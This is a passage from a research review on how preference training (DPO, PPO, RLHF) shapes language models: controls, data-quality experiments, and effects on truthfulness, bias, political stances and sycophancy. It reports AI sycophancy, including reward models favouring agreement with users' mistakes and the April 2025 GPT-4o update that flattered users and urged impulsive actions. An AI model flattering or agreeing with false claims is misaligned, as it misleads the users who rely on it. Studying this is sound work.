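This is smallest at $m = 0$, where training starts. On average, training on shuffled labels therefore discourages the model from changing its preference between the two answers, and DPO no longer moves it towards the stronger model's answer. Shuffling controls for side effects of the training procedure but not for imitation, so a convincing experiment needs both controls. For datasets with scores instead of choices, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) recommends permuting the real scores within each prompt. Newly drawn random scores would differ from the real ones in spread and number of ties.

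*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is one of the few studies with a full set of these controls, although it tests an unusual behaviour. The researchers add a pattern representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways.

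| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | −11.5 |
| DPO, true labels | +14.4 |
| DPO, shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO, reversed labels | −21.8 |
| SFT on chosen answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 |

Imitation did not help, and only training on the true labels produced a model that could tell the two situations apart. The true labels raised the score by 26 points over the SFT model, but shuffled labels also raised it by 12, so only about 14 points of the gain can be attributed to the preference information in the labels.

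In mathematics, the direction of the label mattered much less. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 problems, sampled from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected answers, including pairs that favoured a wrong solution over a right one. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case. Most of this small gain evidently did not depend on choosing the correct solution. It could have come from other differences between the solutions or from the extra training.

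### Imitating a stronger model instead of using its feedback

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) was an early challenge to AI feedback. At the time, developers often ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers asked whether GPT-4 would have been more useful for writing answers than for judging them.

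The experiment used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the feedback condition, each model was first trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained, and the model learned from these choices with DPO. In the imitation conditions, each model was trained with SFT on answers to all the prompts, written by either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

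For some models, training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on those answers alone, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But training only on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage method for every base model. When the first stage used GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing.

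These results show that, for the same prompts, GPT-4's own answers were at least as useful as its preference labels. The feedback condition used answers from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4, so the labels still added something that imitating GPT-3.5 could not.

The grading could have favoured either method. The same model supplied the feedback and judged the final answers, using the same instructions for both, which should have helped the models trained on its feedback. But a judge may also give higher scores to answers in its own style, which would help the models that imitated it.

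A simulation in the same paper suggests why imitation did so well. It has 100 possible answers, and the teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality while the student's centre on the 40th. Learning from preferences between its own answers improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more. The student rarely produced answers as good as the teacher's, so preference training had few such answers to reinforce.

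Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback. People may find it easier to recognise a detailed, accurate answer than to write one, whereas a language model can write an answer as easily as it can judge two. Later results show that preference training can help even after SFT on strong answers. The SFT version of Tulu 3 8B was already trained on human-written and GPT-4o answers, and preference training raised its average score by about 6 points.

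### Varying chosen and rejected answers separately

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO works mainly by teaching a model to resemble the chosen answers. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers, $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

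When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, everything except $\pi_w$ cancels, and the ideal model reproduces the chosen answers. The paper also proves that DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears in the data, and concludes that the chosen answers limit how well the model can perform.

At the small values of $\beta$ ordinarily used, though, the same formula allows a model to go well beyond the chosen answers, because it amplifies any difference between them and the rejected ones, as it does with length. If 60% of chosen answers include a worked example, compared with 40% of both the rejected answers and the model's own, the ideal model includes one 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ but almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. The proof about missing answers also treats each answer as separate, while a neural network generalises from one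 answer to similar ones.

The experiments are stronger evidence that the chosen answers matter. Pan and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst with a Skywork reward model, and paired them in different ways. They also trained a copy by SFT on the best answers alone. The scores are averages of three runs.

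| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 62.1 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
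| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 61.6 |

Using a much better rejected answer ("high" instead of "worst") lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points, while using a much poorer chosen answer ("low" instead of "best") lowered it by 10.7. The poorer chosen answer also narrowed the gap within the pair, so the researchers also tested pairs with a roughly constant gap. In those pairs, better chosen answers raised the score by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised it by only about 1 point.

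The benefit of training on rejected answers as well as good ones varied by benchmark. SFT on the best answers alone achieved 97% of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, and two-thirds of its gain on TruthfulQA, but none of its gains on IFEval and MMLU. On the benchmarks other than AlpacaEval, DPO on best-over-worst pairs scored 1 to 5 points higher than SFT. Even the SFT result relied on preference data, because a reward model trained on such data had picked the answers.

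With 4,603 prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, better chosen answers again raised the AlpacaEval score, but by less. Every version of the data lowered the IFEval score.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

The low-over-worst pairs still produced more than half of the AlpacaEval gain, which is hard to explain if DPO mainly teaches a model to copy good answers. A possible explanation, from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers, the "delta", even if it could write better ones itself.

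They first showed this with a feature that is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference rather than the number of headings in the chosen answers, and DPO greatly exaggerated a one-heading difference.

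To test general ability, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on what remained. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Comparing chosen and rejected answers clearly added something here that imitating the chosen ones could not, though the gain over the starting score was small.

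The main experiment used the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B and the roughly 271,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 mixture. The researchers had two small models from the same family answer each prompt and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, instead of asking GPT-4o to rank answers from strong models.

| Source of pairs | Chosen answers' author: 11-benchmark average | Trained model: average | Chosen answers' author: GSM8K | Trained model: GSM8K |
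|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

Training on the best set of weak pairs worked as well as training on the Tulu 3 mixture, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. This was also true without AlpacaEval, where a shared preference for certain styles could inflate the scores. With that benchmark excluded, both trained models average 66.1, compared with 61.7 for the SFT model.

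The small models are weak on average, but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the SFT model's 31.2, so the trained model may well have improved to 42.6 on that test by imitating it. The GSM8K results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B are clearer, because it scored about 10 points below the SFT model, yet pairs that favoured its answers raised the trained model's score by almost 4 points.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best set. It preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer. GPT-4o's labels did help on TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 57.7 to 62.4, but on average, judging each pair individually did no better than going by which model wrote each answer.

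The researchers explain the result with a proof for a much simpler case, in which a student classifier learns from two teacher classifiers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

The signal depends on the gap between the teachers, not on whether either is better than the student. With a gap of 0.1, the signal is 0.075 for a student at 0.5 but only 0.019 for one at 0.9, so a strong student has less to gain. The method works if this signal outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's own errors. For randomly chosen teachers with many parameters, that part is usually small.

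Later open models adopted the approach. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data in which the two answers contrast strongly, and reports that reinforcement learning worked better after DPO on such pairs than directly after SFT. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), the Olmo 3 developers found that pairs from a larger and a smaller model complemented those ranked by an LLM judge.

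### When both findings can hold

The findings of Pan and Geng conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams trained the same SFT model and found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stops helping beyond some point. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance rose until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have found little effect from the rejected answers because most of their pairs were already past that point, but this is hard to check because they used a different scale.

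The quality of the chosen answers also mattered in both studies. Geng and colleagues gained less when the chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was much weaker than the model they trained. Once the chosen answers were as good as that model's own, better ones added little to the average score on 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found larger gains from better answers, but mostly on AlpacaEval. With the gap held constant, better chosen answers raised GSM8K by only 0.7 to 2.8 points and IFEval by 2 to 3. A developer who wants more attractive chat answers therefore has more reason to pay for excellent examples than one who wants broad improvement.

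Training on preference pairs can fail even when both answers are good and the chosen one is better. Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu model on pairs of answers, one from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and the other from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, and the Tulu model got worse. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected answers that were better than the Tulu model's own.

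Curci and colleagues identify another condition: the difference must not be mainly one of style. If the larger model uses a feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. In one of their datasets, 11 formatting features perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected answers to GSM8K problems. The larger Qwen and Gemma models also wrote the longer answer in more than 80% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and an LLM judge.

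This judge-ranked dataset raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Using the same prompts but answers from a single pair of models lowered the score by an average of 0.1 points across the pairs tested. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did worse with single-pair data than with the judge-ranked dataset. Geng and colleagues, however, had matched the results of a similar judge-ranked dataset by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on single-pair data. The two studies used different trained models, pairs and benchmarks, and neither establishes why their results differ.

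To test their explanation, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and, instead of using a judge, marked the answer from the generally stronger model as chosen. This improved on the typical single pair for three of the four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four models still gained much less than they did with the judge-ranked data. The result is indirect evidence for the style explanation, because the researchers did not directly remove the style differences.

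### Reassigning human preferences at random

Most of these experiments use labels from AI judges, reward models or a rule about model size. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested labels from human votes on human-written answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit questions from SHP and questions from StackExchange, each with several answers.

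The training was a weighted form of SFT, in which answer $i$ to a question receives the weight

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's standardised rank in the votes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the votes affect the weights. With $\lambda = 0$, all answers count equally. With $\lambda = 1$ and three answers, the most popular gets 72% of the weight, the next 21% and the least popular 6%. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, the researchers also trained ten controls on the same answers, with the weights randomly shuffled among the answers to each question. The shuffling removed only the link between the weights and people's votes.

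The researchers then measured how much more likely each model was to produce the preferred answer than the rejected one in unseen pairs. The genuine votes increased this gap more than any of the 40 random reassignments. If the votes carried no information, they would beat all 10 reassignments for a given model and dataset only once in 11 times, and the chance of doing so on both datasets would be at most 1 in 121. Human votes therefore contain information that carries over to new questions and that a model cannot get from the answers alone.

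Training on the genuine votes made unseen human answers less probable than training with equal weights did. All 40 random reassignments lowered their probability at least as much, so uneven weights alone were enough to cause this. The drop is therefore not evidence that people's preferences push models away from how people write.

The experiment does not show that the information in the votes is about quality. Preferred answers in SHP tend to be longer, so a model could predict some of the votes by picking the longer answer. The researchers measured how well the models predicted preferences and how closely they matched human answers, but not whether the models' answers became more helpful or accurate.

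## Effects on truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and expressed values

The crowdworkers who compared answers for HH-RLHF judged which of two was more helpful or more harmful. Nobody asked them whether an answer repeated a stereotype, gave away a phone number or took a side on immigration. Training on their choices can still change all these behaviours, because the preferred answers may differ from what the model would have written, or because the model generalises from something else it has learned.

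### Five tests before and after training on HH-RLHF

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five such effects in four older models (Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B). They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained one copy further with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before and after SFT, and again after PPO or DPO. The table shows changes averaged across the four models and both methods.

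| Property | Test | What the score measures | Change in score | When most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | about 1,200 sentence openings likely to draw toxic text | the most toxic of five continuations | negligible | small rise in SFT, small fall afterwards |
| Stereotypical bias | 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups | how often the model agrees | +150% | SFT |
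| Machine ethics | 983 descriptions of immoral actions | how often the model fails to call the action wrong | −31% (an improvement) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | 817 TruthfulQA questions | how often the model picks the true answer | −25% | SFT |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for personal details marked as private | how often the model reveals them | +12% | PPO or DPO |

These are relative changes, not percentage points, so a 25% fall in truthfulness would take a model from 40% correct to 30%. On the ethics test, the average failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The average drop across the two methods was about 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting rate. The bias score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, where 1 would mean agreeing with every stereotype.

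The ethics and bias results may both come from the model becoming more likely to answer "Yes". In both tests, the model chooses between "Yes" and "No". Every action in the ethics test is wrong, so "Yes, this is wrong" is always the right answer. In the bias test, "Yes, I agree" is always the biased answer. A general shift toward "Yes" would therefore improve the ethics score and worsen the bias score, even if the model's ethical judgments and biases stayed the same. To rule this out, the ethics test would need some harmless actions and the bias test some statements that deserve agreement.

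Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. But the prompts in the bias test present each stereotype as "a statement", not as the user's own opinion, so a general tendency to say "Yes" would explain the result at least as well. The scoring can also exaggerate a small change because it uses only the model's most likely answer. If the probability of "Yes" rose from 48% to 52% on every statement, the bias score would jump from 0 to 1.

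The privacy test measures only which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. In the example prompt, the system instructions define phone numbers as private, the user lists four people's numbers, and the same user then asks for one of them. A model that answers breaks the system instruction but reveals nothing the user did not already know. Training on helpfulness would probably lead it to favour the user's request.

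Most of the rise in bias and most of the fall in truthfulness came from SFT, which trained the models to imitate HH-RLHF's chosen answers, rather than from training them to prefer those answers to the rejected ones. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers made the models slightly more toxic, while learning to prefer them to the rejected ones made the models less toxic.

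The experiment has no control trained on a different set of conversations, so it cannot show whether the effects were specific to HH-RLHF or whether any chat data would have changed these base models in similar ways. The researchers estimated which training examples contributed most to each change and suggest removing the harmful ones, but they did not retrain a model without them. They expect larger models to show the same trends but did not test this.

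### Why truthfulness fell here but rose elsewhere

Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on HH-RLHF raised the truthfulness of Tulu 2 13B by 9 points. This is partly compatible with the drop in truthfulness that Li and colleagues found, because the experiments began at different stages. Tulu 2 had already gone through SFT on other data, and Ivison and colleagues used HH-RLHF only for DPO. In the study by Li and colleagues, most of the drop happened during SFT on HH-RLHF's own answers, and later training did not reverse it. Training a model to imitate those answers could make it less truthful, even if training it to prefer them to worse answers makes it more truthful.

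The tests also differ. Ivison and colleagues graded answers that the model wrote in its own words. Li and colleagues gave the model four or five possible answers and asked it to repeat the correct one, which small models can get wrong for reasons unrelated to truth. In the paper's example, the model gives the number of the true option followed by the text of a false one. Before training, the models repeated one of the options between 92% and 100% of the time. The paper does not report this rate after training on HH-RLHF, which might have made the models more likely to reply in their own words.

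Random guessing would get 20% to 25% of these questions right. If a small model started at 32%, a relative fall of 25% would take it to 24%, about the level of guessing. The study is good evidence that SFT on HH-RLHF does not improve small base models' scores on this test, but weaker evidence that preference training makes models believe, or repeat, more falsehoods.

### How models answer contested questions

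*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions that models take on questions with no correct answer, and how these positions change during training. The 550 questions came from PRISM, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. A model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

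The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used either WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. The choice of dataset strongly affected the models' answers. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15.

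The models had largely copied the positions in the data. In a sample of relevant examples, 72% of WildChat was neutral, while 67% of Alpaca was supportive. The researchers examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals or similar replies rather than balanced answers. They attribute this to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the replies.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and stops widening the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the share of answers taking each position.

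| Topic | Position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
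| Climate action | neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion, but SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate action means roughly 27 more supportive answers in every 100. Its shift of 0.18 on immigration is larger than Alpaca's 0.15, yet the paper treats Alpaca's shift as evidence that SFT strongly sets a model's values.

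Neutrality fell in all nine cases. If much of the models' neutrality consisted of refusals learned from WildChat, preference training may have made them more willing to answer, and an answer is more likely than a refusal to take a side. The direction of the shift depended on the method. On the same pairs, PPO and SimPO moved the climate answers towards support, while DPO moved them towards opposition.

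### Why most preference pairs move values so little

According to the paper, this is because the two answers in a typical pair express nearly the same position. Suppose someone asks whether a country should accept more immigrants, and both answers list arguments for and against, one in more detail. The label can teach a model to give more detail, but not which position to take on immigration. The researchers measured the distance between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers and found that it was very small for most pairs in both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

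This measurement is a distance, so it doesn't show which side a difference favours. Large differences in a minority of pairs could cancel out, or they could all favour the same side. If so, training could amplify them, as it does with a modest skew in length. The average difference in each direction would better predict how the model will change.

To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset of answers that clearly disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had Qwen 2.5 72B write a supportive and an opposed answer to each. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive answers marked as chosen and one with the opposed answers marked as chosen. The table shows how far training on each version moved Llama 3B, after SFT on WildChat, towards the position that version favoured.

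| Topic | PPO: towards support | PPO: towards opposition | DPO: towards support | DPO: towards opposition | SimPO: towards support | SimPO: towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

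DPO training on fewer than 10,000 pairs was enough to reverse a model's position on abortion, and the position it took depended only on which answer the labels favoured. Preference training can therefore change values, so the small effect of the standard datasets must be at least partly due to their content.

The comparison between methods is less reliable. The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens positions a model already leans towards and only partly moves it towards others, but a rise of 0.90 in opposition to abortion is close to a complete reversal. They also list a learning rate for DPO 20 times that for PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of DPO's larger effect. PPO may not always preserve values. The paper reports PPO shifts of up to 0.54 in models trained with SFT on Alpaca, but it prints identical figures for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be wrong.

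Some evidence suggests that SFT matters more than later training. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* described an informal experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained models and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both versions scored similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn against extending the result to other model families. They did not report scores for the pretrained models alone, so some of these properties could predate SFT.

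Despite these results, preference data can still affect a model indirectly through SFT. Developers often use answers from existing chat models as SFT examples, and those models have usually been through preference training. For example, whatever training taught GPT-3.5 to decline political questions also influenced the models later fine-tuned on its refusals in WildChat.

### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

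*Sycophancy* is the tendency to put agreement with users ahead of accuracy, for example by accepting a false claim or praising a bad plan. Preference training could plausibly cause it as a side effect, since people may like being told they are right. An analysis of HH-RLHF by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

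Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. Consider a prompt containing a false belief. Before preference training, the model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers and corrects it in the rest. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer receives a reward $g$ higher than every correcting one. Since the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, its new rate of agreement is

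$$\frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{p\,e^{g/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed with the false belief in 30% of its answers would do so in 76% after training. A model that answered reliably, agreeing only 1% of the time, would rise to 7%. The same label bias therefore does the most damage where the model's answers were already mixed.

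In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers, so agreement increases if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score better on average.

The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

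These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, and training a model to maximise their reward should make it less sycophantic on those prompts. The researchers checked this by sampling several answers from a chat model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples produced more agreement on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. This result is close to mathematically guaranteed, so the more informative finding is that the reward models favoured agreement over the truth on a large minority of prompts. In a separate comparison, a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

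### Agreement in three sets of human preferences

A model should agree with a user who makes a correct claim, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the roughly 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim.

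Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, classified each claim as valid, false, contested, unsupported or impossible to verify. It also rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In a validation test on 299 other examples, the grading method matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time.

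| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Only chosen answer agrees inappropriately | Only rejected answer agrees inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, because ties are the most common result and inappropriate agreement is only 0 to 2 points more common among chosen answers. But a model can't learn about agreement from pairs whose answers are equally agreeable. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, people chose it in 58% of cases in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot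 Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

A 55% to 59% preference for the more agreeable answer is similar in size to the skew towards longer answers in many datasets, which is enough to change a model noticeably. The preference therefore matters even though it affects few pairs. However, the audit did not hold other qualities constant. The more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete, so some of the preference may not be for agreement itself.

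The preference for agreement is partly justified, because chosen answers were less likely to challenge a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen answer did so in 2.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did so in 6.3%. Training on such pairs could improve a model by teaching it not to contradict users who are right, but it could also teach the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded.

The datasets differ most when agreement is least appropriate, as when users make false claims about moral or personal matters. In those cases, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−2.3 points). As the potential harm of a mistake increased, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to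 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The annotators' role may explain some of this. Arena visitors vote on replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Testing this would require independent people to judge the same pairs, which neither team did.

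The percentage of pairs in which people prefer the answer that agrees with the user cannot fully predict what a reward model will learn, because clear preferences count for more than slight ones. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the relevant quantity is the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Suppose people choose it 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model favours correction on average. A few very clear preferences against sycophancy could therefore offset many weak preferences for it.

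Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not measure this directly because they did not train a model on the human preferences. Instead, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with an AI judge providing the rewards. The judge followed written criteria that emphasised either a value, such as empathy or supportiveness, or its opposite. Some criteria written by Claude Opus equated the value with agreement. Those for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

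After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised the value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and 37.9% when they were neutral. The effect appeared for all 20 values, but the researchers had selected these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that preference data can still encourage inappropriate agreement when an AI judge replaces human annotators, but it doesn't show that typical AI-labelled datasets do so.

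### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version the next day.

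OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies. OpenAI wrote that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had earlier said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

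Besides the ratings, the update included new ways of using memory and more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, training on rewards does not inevitably produce sycophancy, since the primary reward had been limiting it.

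This account is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish sycophancy measurements from before and after the update, or for a version without the user ratings. Memory could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short user profile before a question, its rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28% to 46% without further training.

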